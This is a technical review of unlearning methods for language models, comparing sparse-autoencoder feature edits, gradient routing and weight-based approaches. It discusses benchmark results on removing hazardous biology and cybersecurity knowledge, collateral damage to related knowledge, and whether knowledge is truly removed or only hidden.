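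Absorption leaves gaps in unlearning. For example, switching off a general virus feature would miss any virus whose own feature had absorbed it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a typical case in which a feature is active on 95 percent of the right tokens, with no apparent pattern in the 5 percent it misses. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

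There is also no single correct list of features. Leask and colleagues took dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger ones to smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionaries had missed some information. Others repeated information the smaller dictionaries already contained, in finer or combined form. For example, a small dictionary might describe a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square", while a large one has a single feature for "blue square", because training favors using fewer active features.

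To examine features that combine several concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Because the decoder directions overlap, subtracting the Einstein feature also weakens the scientist direction, but only on inputs where the encoder activates the Einstein feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

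A dictionary may not learn a clean feature for a narrow target, such as details about one author. Training favors features that reconstruct whatever varies most, and these details vary little compared with general properties of the text. Zehavi and colleagues measured the difference in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The three main directions of the background text had about 329 times as much energy (average squared size) as the three main directions left in the forget text after they removed the background. At that ratio, capturing another 1 percent of the background reduces the reconstruction error about three times as much as capturing the whole target.

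The SCALPEL method changes how the dictionary is trained. It rewards features that stay the same across paraphrases of one author's facts and differ from those for retained authors and Wikipedia text. It also reserves a block of features for the target author. In an ordinary dictionary, the five best features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background. The new reward raised this ratio to 4.0, and the reserved block raised it to 24.5.

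Every dictionary used the same layer and the same steps for selecting and subtracting features, so this comparison isolates the benefit of better units. On TOFU, removing an author with ordinary dictionary features greatly reduced the model's general usefulness, while SCALPEL did much less damage. SCALPEL roughly matched RMU and a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. Zehavi and colleagues tested three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The dictionary's training data must include the forget set, which was not the case for the dictionaries in the other unlearning studies.

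### What happens without the module

All these methods leave the knowledge in the weights. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the methods may still suit models that people can use only through a company's servers, where the company controls what runs. ARIA kept the cybersecurity score at or below 0.25 percent even after further fine-tuning, but the detector was still attached. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the biosecurity questions and then attached DSG, the score gradually rose.

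Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the module instead of using the attack. Removing the module restores all the knowledge at once, with no training, and Khoriaty and colleagues call this removal trivial.

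## Writing feature removal into the weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, the removal has to be in the weights themselves. But a dictionary feature describes activations, so a method must turn the feature's removal into a weight change. It can rewrite the weights that produce the feature, or train the model until the feature stops appearing.

### Rewriting each neuron's output vector

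Each neuron in an MLP layer has an output vector, the list of outgoing weights that multiply its activation. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output vector vᵢ, the layer's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, PISCES, on this sum. Because the output vectors lie in the same space as the layer's output, a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs can also break down the vectors.

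PISCES first finds features that represent the concept. It multiplies each feature's direction by the model's last weight matrix to find which words the feature makes more or less likely. It selects the features whose words mostly concern the concept, and a person then checks the selection.

PISCES then applies the encoder to every neuron's output vector. It selects the neurons whose reading for a selected feature is at least a fraction τ of the highest reading for that feature. In each of these neurons' output vectors, it sets the feature to −μ times the highest reading, rebuilds the vector with the decoder, and writes it back into the model. It leaves the other neurons unchanged because rebuilding a vector introduces small errors, which add up.

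If the highest reading is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1, a neuron with a reading of 3 qualifies for editing, and PISCES changes its reading to −4. At an activation of 2, the neuron previously added 6 units of the concept to the output and now subtracts 8, even when an unrelated topic activates it. This 14-unit drop also removes 4.2 units from a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept's direction. PISCES preserves most of what a shared neuron does, which deleting the neuron would not, but it still damages features that overlap with the concept.

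Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the edited models open-ended questions about each concept and about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They also fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions, then retested it. ELM, one of the rival methods, trains an adapter to make the model's predictions about the concept resemble its predictions about a harmless one. The table gives all scores as percentages of the unedited model's score.

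| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Following instructions | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
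| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

On Gemma, PISCES removed more than RMU and did less damage, although the 95 percent confidence intervals for similar topics overlap. On Llama, the two methods scored within one point of each other on every measure except relearning. PISCES resisted relearning much better on both models, but more than half of the target knowledge still came back. A low score after relearning can also indicate damage. MEMIT's score on Gemma was almost as low as PISCES's, but MEMIT had halved the model's ability to follow instructions.

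The results depended on how well the dictionary's features matched the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated whether the selected features matched it exactly, so a feature for sports in general did not count as a match for baseball. Across the 11 concepts on Gemma, better matches were associated with more complete removal (a correlation of −0.72 with the remaining accuracy). PISCES worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and worse on uranium, which lacked them. Removing concepts that required more features also tended to lower the MMLU score more (a correlation of −0.64), probably because of the rebuilding errors. A broad target such as hazardous virology may well require many features.

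These results don't show that features are better units to edit than weights or neurons. RMU trains on text about the concept, whereas PISCES does no training of its own but uses dictionaries that others trained on a large amount of text, and a person checks its features. The comparison selected from 100 settings for each method, but nobody ran the PISCES procedure with neurons in place of features.

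How well PISCES works also seems to depend on the form of the question. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) left it out of the main results of *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* because it did poorly at removing answers to multiple-choice questions. Two of the three had worked on PISCES, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. They explain that PISCES is meant to suppress what a model produces in open-ended text. This fits its method of selecting features by the words they promote, since a model can stop producing an answer and still recognize it in a list.

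### Training the model to stop activating features

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, leave the choice of weight changes to training. Their method counts the tokens on which each dictionary feature is active in hazardous and harmless text, and keeps the features with the largest difference. It then drops any feature whose total activation on the hazardous text is not sufficiently larger than on the harmless text. Finally, it trains an adapter with three penalties:

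- on hazardous text, the activation of the selected features;
- on harmless text, the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones;
- on a few sentences about the topic, the same distance at the last layer, to keep the model fluent.

Training can suppress a feature on hazardous text and preserve it on harmless text, which a fixed edit along the feature's direction cannot do. This matters because some of the selected features were active on both kinds of text. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, labelled as related to flowers, was also active on text about viral replication. Another, labelled as related to financial crises, was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism.

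Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method on WMDP. The table shows the biosecurity results. Another language model rated the fluency of responses to biology prompts from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Biosecurity (%) | School and college biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
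| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP preserved biology knowledge much better than RMU at a similar level of removal. Biology is a more demanding test than the history and geography questions in earlier work with dictionary features, though this test doesn't single out virology. The advantage was smaller on cybersecurity, where CRISP lowered Llama's score on the hazardous questions to 29.4 percent and RMU to 33.7 percent. CRISP also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.3 points, while RMU left it unchanged. The gain in fluency may come from the third penalty, which RMU lacks and which is unrelated to dictionary features.

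CRISP's advantage only partly carried over to a different benchmark. Suslik and colleagues retested CRISP and RMU on 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions. On Llama, RMU did better on every measure of knowledge. It lowered accuracy on the target concepts from 84.4 to 22.8 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for CRISP, and kept slightly more knowledge of similar topics and a higher MMLU score. On Gemma, CRISP lowered accuracy on the target concepts further than RMU did (to 32.9 percent, compared with 43.4) and kept more of the MMLU score, but it kept slightly less knowledge of similar topics.

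After relearning, accuracy on the target concepts rose to 76 percent for CRISP and 70 percent for RMU on Llama, and to about 55 percent for both on Gemma. Choosing features from a dictionary did not make CRISP's removal more durable than RMU's, possibly because CRISP's penalty depends only on what the encoder detects. The model can satisfy the penalty by carrying the same information in directions that the selected features miss.

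*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison between RMU and a similar method, SSPU. SSPU draws its random target direction only from combinations of the features least active on forget text. It also penalizes weight changes that fall outside the space of the features most specific to that text. Both methods trained the same MLP weights in three layers of Gemma 2 2B, with the same data, learning rate and random seed.

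SSPU lowered the cybersecurity score from 37.6 to 23.9 percent, while RMU lowered it to 27.1 percent. SSPU scored slightly lower than RMU on MMLU (55.6 against 56.0 percent) but higher on school mathematics (42.1 against 39.8 percent). The dictionary may therefore have helped a little. But guessing gives 25 percent on the cybersecurity questions, so RMU had left little to remove, and both results come from a single seed.

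Wang and colleagues report no run with random directions in place of the features, so it is also unclear whether the features themselves produced the gain. Their procedure doesn't force the space of irrelevant features to be perpendicular to the relevant ones, though they describe it that way. They used 1,024 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If each of the two spaces had 1,024 dimensions and they were placed at random, about 44 percent of the squared length of a vector in one would lie in the other.

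### Features and neurons on the same facts

The most direct comparison of features with neurons is in *The Knowledge Microscope* by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025). They invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, and wrote six versions of a question about each one. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to erase the facts by setting weights in the second matrix of the MLP layers to zero.

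The neuron method finds neurons linked to a fact and deletes all their outgoing weights. The feature method, FeatureErase, finds dictionary features that are strongly active on the fact and uses the decoder to identify the neurons each feature involves. It then deletes weights where a feature's involvement exceeds a threshold. Higher figures are better in every row of the table except the last.

| Measure | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
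|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions the model fails | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Reworded private questions it fails | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated questions it answers correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.128 | 0.366 | 0.082 | 0.234 |

FeatureErase removed more knowledge than the neuron method and did less damage on both models. The difference was largest on reworded questions, where the neuron method mostly failed. Both edits also damaged unrelated knowledge, and even after FeatureErase the smaller model failed 40 percent of unrelated questions.

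A poor choice of neurons could explain this result, but a difference in edit strength would not, because a stronger edit usually removes more and also damages more. The neurons came from an existing attribution method, while the features came from a simple threshold on activation, so the two edits differ in their selection method as well as in the units they change. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that different questions about the same fact can activate different neurons, which would account for the failure on reworded questions.

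It is also unclear whether the two edits used different units. Chen and colleagues write that FeatureErase deletes single weights, but their formula deletes whole columns, each holding all the outgoing weights of one neuron. The positions they define for single weights use the feature's number as the row number. That cannot be right for the smaller model, because the dictionary has 36,864 features and the matrix has only 2,304 rows. If the formula describes what they ran, both methods deleted whole neurons, and the experiment compared two ways of choosing them. The experiment would still show that a dictionary helps find the right neurons.

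Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary facts by switching units off while the model ran. In the smaller model, switching off the strongly active features of the MLP layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by 73 percent, while switching off neurons lowered it by 45 percent. Switching off features taken from the activations after the MLP layer lowered it by 85 percent, but those activations also carry the output of earlier layers, so the comparison with neurons is less fair. All the feature results include the error from reconstructing the activations, which can itself lower the probability.

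*PrivacyScalpel* (2025) shows how much this error can matter. It compares editing features with editing neurons at run time in a Gemma 2 2B model trained on Enron emails. Before editing, the model revealed email addresses in 5.15 percent of tests. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), switching off features reduced this to zero and kept more than 99.4 percent of the model's performance, a better trade-off than editing neurons. But at every layer tested except layer 9, where the method intervenes, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the leakage even with no features switched off. In a comparison at those other layers, some of the reduction credited to switching off features would have come from the reconstruction error.

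Features and neurons sometimes nearly coincide. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, and found that many of their features closely match a single neuron in input direction, output direction and activity. Selecting such a feature is almost the same as selecting the neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much dictionaries add because recent work on tracing a model's computations has not used neurons as a baseline. It recommends that new dictionary methods include this baseline.

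### No matched test against Fisher-selected weights

No published experiment appears to compare selecting weights by Fisher information with selecting dictionary features on the same model and forget set, with everything else equal. In the closest test, by Muhamed and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, their gated features removed far more biosecurity knowledge than SSD did. But the gate acts only on flagged prompts, while SSD's changes apply to every input, so the gap cannot be attributed to the choice of features over weights.

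The Fisher ratio that Muhamed and colleagues use to rank their features concerns the autoencoder's weights, not the language model's, so it doesn't test whether Fisher scores can find the right weights in the language model.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, which ran the same one-step method with diagonal and K-FAC curvature, shows what a matched test could look like. For features, the experimenter would choose the matrices to edit, the data and the training loss in advance, then use either Fisher ratios or a dictionary to select which changes to allow. The two edits would also have to be equally large. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), which removed unwanted information from vectors that represent whole documents, shows why. Removing many directions found with an autoencoder looked better than removing the single main direction of variation,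 but it was not consistently better than removing a comparable number of main directions.

Suslik and colleagues edited directions in another part of the model, the token embeddings, which are the rows of weights that stand for individual tokens. Their method, EMBER, uses matrix factorization instead of an autoencoder to find directions that small groups of tokens share. It then subtracts the directions related to the target concept from the tokens that contain them, at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary. As a well-matched control, they added noise of adjustable strength to the same embeddings, in proportion to the size of EMBER's edit to each token.

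On Llama, EMBER lowered accuracy on the target concepts from 84.4 to 45.8 percent and accuracy on similar topics from 92.4 to 85.4 percent. Noise in the same weights lowered target accuracy only to 76.9 percent, so the direction of the change mattered. After an edit that combined EMBER with changes to the MLP layers, Gemma no longer recognized Harry Potter but could still describe Prince Harry, although both names contain an edited token. But embeddings are an easier target than MLP weights, because the model uses a token's row only when that token occurs.

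*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that Fisher selection would do well in such a test. The study made image classifiers forget one of ten classes while training only half of the weights. Selecting weights by Fisher information or by gradient size gave nearly the same half. The study measured how tightly the forgotten images still clustered inside the network, on a scale where 1 is a tight cluster and values near zero mean no distinct cluster. The score was 0.66 before unlearning, 0.61 with the Fisher selection, 0.67 with a random selection and −0.09 in a network retrained without the class. Half of the weights is a large selection, so a smaller one might show a larger difference between the methods.

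Zehavi and colleagues' contrastive autoencoder, SCALPEL, finds more author-specific features than an ordinary dictionary. They also prove that this specificity limits how much removing the features disturbs other text on average. If every selected feature is at least 20 times as active on the author's text as on the background text, and the features' average activations on the author's text add up to 10, then subtracting them shifts the background activations by at most 0.5 on average. The bound does not limit the shift's effect on answers, and because it is an average, it gives little protection to rare knowledge.

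Zehavi and colleagues checked the score on 50 pairs of authors and features. Features with higher scores generally gave a better balance between forgetting and retention. The researchers attribute the exceptions to the score ignoring the feature's direction.

SCALPEL works only at run time. Zehavi and colleagues call permanent weight changes guided by its features the natural next step. They doubt that SSPU's method of changing the weights would work for a single TOFU author, because it requires a topic with a largely separate space of directions, and text about one author overlaps heavily with text about the others.

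## Damage from lack of room and damage from related knowledge

In the earlier examples, the overlap arose mostly because unrelated features shared too few dimensions. Knowledge can also share structure because it is related. Someone designing a vaccine and someone making a virus more dangerous both need to know how viruses enter cells, and a model gains little by storing that knowledge twice.

The term "entanglement" covers both damage from lack of room and damage from related knowledge, and researchers usually measure it without distinguishing the two. The difference matters to developers because a wider network or a better-targeted edit might reduce damage from lack of room, but when the knowledge is related, someone has to decide how much of it to give up.

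### A network with room for every feature

If a network were wide enough for every feature to have its own neuron, deleting a neuron would delete only one feature, so there would be no damage from crowding. Even the crude method of scoring and deleting single weights would work, because the axes would line up with the features.

Suppose a model uses ten features to answer hazardous questions and ten to answer vaccine questions, with seven of them shared (the numbers are invented). An editor can delete the three features used only for hazardous questions without harming the vaccine answers. But if the model can still work out the hazardous answers from the other seven, the editor must delete some of those too, and the vaccine answers get worse. Extra neurons don't help, because the model uses the same seven features for both kinds of question.

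In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) likewise say that removing a model's capability in either general biology or biological weapons may necessarily harm its capability in the other. The amount of harm depends on how many features the two share and how much the editor wants to remove.

In real networks, the two causes occur together. Related features tend to have overlapping directions, so deleting one direction can harm a related subject both through the overlap and through the facts the two subjects share. A real model might also store a shared fact twice, once for each context, and shared knowledge would then cause less damage than in the thought experiment.

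### Giving a topic its own weights

Researchers can build a rough version of this network for one topic. Ordinary training lets every example update every weight. Gradient routing, a method from Cloud and colleagues, multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, and a mask value of zero blocks the update. Researchers can reserve some weights for an unwanted topic, block that topic's updates elsewhere, and delete the reserved weights after training. LACUNA also uses masked training to confine knowledge to chosen weights, but does so to test unlearning methods.

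The labels don't have to cover all the text about a topic. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a language model. Tokens they hadn't routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became aligned with that dimension, an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part of the model has useful features for a topic, the model also uses them on unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the topic.

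They also routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The deletion looked selective only after the model was briefly trained on web text and then on two hazardous examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its starting value on hazardous biology text and 0.03 above on web text.

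Selective gradient masking (SGTM) does less damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, and they treated the training text in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology pass through the whole model but update only the reserved weights.
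- A random tenth of the other articles passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles update all the weights as usual.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero and compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives compute penalties, where 38 percent means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 38 percent less computation.

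| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | General subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The weak filter's 7 percent damage occurred without any edit. The model was trained without the biology articles, and the computation this saved went to training on other text, which is why its general score improved. It still did worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Crowding can't explain this, since there was no biology knowledge to cut out. Biology articles evidently help a model predict text on neighbouring subjects.

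The damage from SGTM also fits the thought experiment. Biology had its own weights, and deleting them harmed performance on related subjects far more than on culture, geography and history. Absorption probably adds to the damage, because medical articles also train the reserved weights, and deleting those weights removes whatever the model stored there from these articles. The resemblance is loose, though, because reserving 64 neurons per layer doesn't give every biology feature its own neuron, and the layers still pass information to one another through a shared space.

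The removal was fairly durable. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a half-biology mix, the SGTM model needed 350 steps to regain the original loss on biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, while a model edited with RMU needed 50.

Gradient routing also works in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave topics such as virology and cybersecurity their own small removable modules. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave results close to those of training on filtered data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing with a 32-billion-parameter model, though it routed updates into adapters on a frozen, pretrained model.

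### Separating biology from the rest

All of these methods delete weights that training had set aside. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead used SGTM to test whether ordinary unlearning does less collateral damage in a model that keeps the two kinds of knowledge further apart. They changed the model while keeping the data and the algorithms fixed, whereas earlier studies had compared datasets or unlearning algorithms on a fixed model.

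They trained six models with Shilov and colleagues' architecture and Wikipedia data. Each model used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its training steps and ordinary training before that. This time they didn't delete the reserved weights or give the unlearning algorithms any information about them.

To check that SGTM had separated the subjects, the researchers averaged each article's final-layer activations into one point and compared the groups of points for biology, the adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) and the general subjects. By all three of their measures, biology moved away from the rest as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent, so the six models formed two groups, one more entangled and one more separated. The adjacent subjects also moved away from the general subjects, but only a quarter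 to a third as much as biology did.

They then ran three unlearning methods on every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularization (WDR). WGA raises the loss on biology, mainly on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on the retained text. WDR trains on the retained text while pushing all the weights away from their starting values. They tried four to six settings for each method, with five random seeds per setting.

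The table compares the models at the point where each one's loss on biology has risen by 0.4, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a third. It gives the rise in loss on other text for the model trained without SGTM, as a multiple of the rise in the most separated models.

| Unlearning method | Retained subjects | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
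| WDR | about 1.3 times, within the margin of error | same order, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The result is clearest with WGA, where the models fall into the same two groups on both retained and adjacent subjects. With RMU, the model trained with 20 percent SGTM breaks the trend by doing about as well as the separated group. RMU also did so little damage that a fourfold difference is tiny in absolute terms, and the models showed no clear order on adjacent subjects. WDR's objective contains no biology text, so it cannot target biology directly, which may be why separating the subjects helped it so little.

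This is good evidence that entanglement causes some collateral damage, but much weaker evidence about superposition. All six models have the same width, and nobody counted their features or measured how many share a direction. SGTM may have moved biology's features into less crowded directions, or it may have made the models learn separate copies of facts that biology shares with other subjects. Either change would separate the clouds and reduce the collateral damage from unlearning, but only the first would reduce crowding.

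Wybitul and colleagues warn that changing the training may have changed other properties of the models. One may be where biology knowledge is stored, since SGTM gathers it into a small set of weights as well as separating its activations. Another may be how well the models knew biology. In Shilov and colleagues' tests with the same settings, a model trained entirely with SGTM had a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues corrected for the different starting points by measuring each change from the model's own starting loss, but removing poorly learned knowledge may still do less damage to other knowledge.

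Each level of SGTM also had just one training run, because the five seeds varied only the unlearning. All three unlearning methods ran on the same six models, so their agreement can't show that six newly trained models would behave the same way.

A more direct way to test for crowding would be to train networks of different widths on the same text, make each forget the target knowledge to the same degree, and compare the damage. Less damage in wider networks would point to crowding, while similar damage at every width would point to related knowledge. The test could miss crowding, though, because a wider network may use its extra room to learn more features and end up just as crowded.

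### What measures of overlap pick up

In models trained the ordinary way, researchers can only measure overlap and see whether it predicts damage, which it usually does. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain why in a simple case where gradient ascent removes one training example from a linear model. The extra squared error on another example, compared with retraining, grows with the square of its inner product with the removed example. For examples of equal length, a cosine of 0.5 with the removed example means 25 times as much extra error as a cosine of 0.1. When they removed the nines from a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digits that the network represented most similarly to nines.

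The formula contains only the overlap, so it applies whatever causes the overlap. Comparing the edited model with a retrained one excludes losses that no edit could avoid, such as the weak filter's 7 percent. But not all of the remaining damage comes from lack of room. A fact that appears in both biology and medical articles would survive retraining, so an edit that deletes it does avoidable harm because the subjects are related.

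Language models show a similar pattern. *PreUnlearn* (2026) applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the text nearest the forget set, 3.8-fold further out and 2.4-fold furthest away. In *RippleBench* (2025), accuracy fell on questions close in meaning to the unlearned biology and, for nearly all methods, recovered with distance. Since that benchmark orders its questions by topic, it mostly measures damage from related knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance in the model's own representations instead and also found that damage declined with distance, but items could be close there either because they are related or because the model lacks room to separate them.

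*PrivUn* (2026) found damage that is harder to attribute to related knowledge. Removing some people's private details also affected other people's, and the damage did not follow logical links such as who knew whom. One explanation is lack of room. Another is that email addresses and phone numbers look alike no matter whose they are, so a model may handle them with the same features.

#### Entities with aligned representations

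Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for damage between entities that seem largely unrelated. They recorded a model's activations at each entity's name in every layer, rescaled them to vary equally in all directions, and compared entities by cosine similarity. They counted two entities as aligned if the similarity reached 0.9 in at least one layer.

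The researchers then unlearned one group of entities and tested another that was never in the forget set, scoring answers from 0 to 1. The results are averages across two models, three subject areas and two unlearning methods. When the removed entities were aligned with the tested ones, scores on the tested entities fell by 0.331, while scores on unrelated entities fell by 0.082. When the researchers instead removed an equal number of random entities, scores on the tested entities fell by only 0.052. The aligned and random removals were not matched for how thoroughly the model forgot the removed entities, which could explain part of the gap.

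Li and colleagues attribute the damage to superposition. Their best argument is that the aligned pairs don't look related. Across 10,078 pairs, the average alignment was 0.991, but the names had little spelling in common (0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their similarity in meaning, measured with a separate language model, was a moderate 0.657. Li and colleagues give no figure for random pairs, so it is hard to tell from this score how related the aligned pairs are.

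The alignment also seems too strong for crowding alone. A network short of room would have less interference if it spread small overlaps across many entities than if it gave two entities almost the same direction. In 30 pairs examined more closely, the cosine was 0.9996 when the model processed the name by itself, but only 0.26 when the name appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated entities. The 0.9996 may therefore reflect how the model first processes a short name, before it has retrieved much about the entity. The measure predicts damage well, but it can't be clearly attributed to either cause.

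#### Overlapping concepts in image generators

The cause is easier to identify in image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns a written prompt into a picture. They ran 50 prompts for each concept and recorded the activations at one layer, halfway through generation. Their overlap coefficient κ is the share of a concept's activations that lie close to those of at least one neighbouring concept. "Close" means no farther apart than two of the concept's own activations typically are. κ was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs.

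They also derive a lower limit on the damage:

average shift in other concepts' activations ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the removed concept still appears, and L is the fastest rate at which a concept's probability can change as the activations move. If the removal is complete, the limit for dogs is 3.3 times the limit for castles. The reasoning is that removal has to move every activation in the concept's region, including those in the part shared with other concepts.

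The proof has a weak step because κ is a share of the removed concept's region, while the damage is an average over prompts for other concepts. The limit follows only if the share of those prompts that also fall in the overlap is at least κ. For dogs, that share would have to be at least 89 percent, which is plausible if the other concepts are dog breeds but implausible if they include castles and cars.

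The experiments don't depend on that step. Wang and colleagues tried thirteen methods. Averaged over five concepts, no method removed more than 90 percent of a concept while preserving more than 80 percent of its neighbours. STEREO, an aggressive method, showed the clearest link with overlap.

| Concept removed | Overlap coefficient | Neighbours preserved by STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
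| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

The trend was much weaker for five other concepts, including snakes, trees and cars. As the coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average preserved by four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent.

This coefficient mainly measures relatedness, because the researchers chose each concept's possible neighbours by meaning before measuring any overlap. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador". A generator that can still draw a labrador can still draw a dog, so no amount of extra room would let an editor remove "dog" and keep "labrador".

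Crowding would be easier to see in unrelated concepts, which Wang and colleagues used as controls. STEREO preserved 71 percent of these on average. The other six fine-tuning methods preserved at least 90 percent of them but only 58 to 81 percent of related concepts, so most of the damage from those six methods fell on the related ones. Even the loss on the controls may not come from crowding, because an aggressive edit can degrade a generator's pictures in general.

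## Knowledge removed and knowledge hidden

Most forgetting scores in the earlier comparisons measure what a model answers after an edit. A model that fails to answer may have lost the knowledge in the edit, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer express it. The difference matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them, which may bring hidden knowledge back.

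### A criterion for removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, a different answer would have led to the same edited weights, apart from the randomness of training. For example, a model that has lost the fact of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 may pick either year, as long as its pick does not depend on which year is correct. If unlearning teaches the model to avoid the correct year, the weights still contain the answer, because the year it avoids reveals it. The definition applies only to facts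 that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, because that would require retraining it with different answers. Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, fine-tune the edited model on four fifths of them, and ask it about the remaining fifth. Knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the others, so any answer that comes back must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

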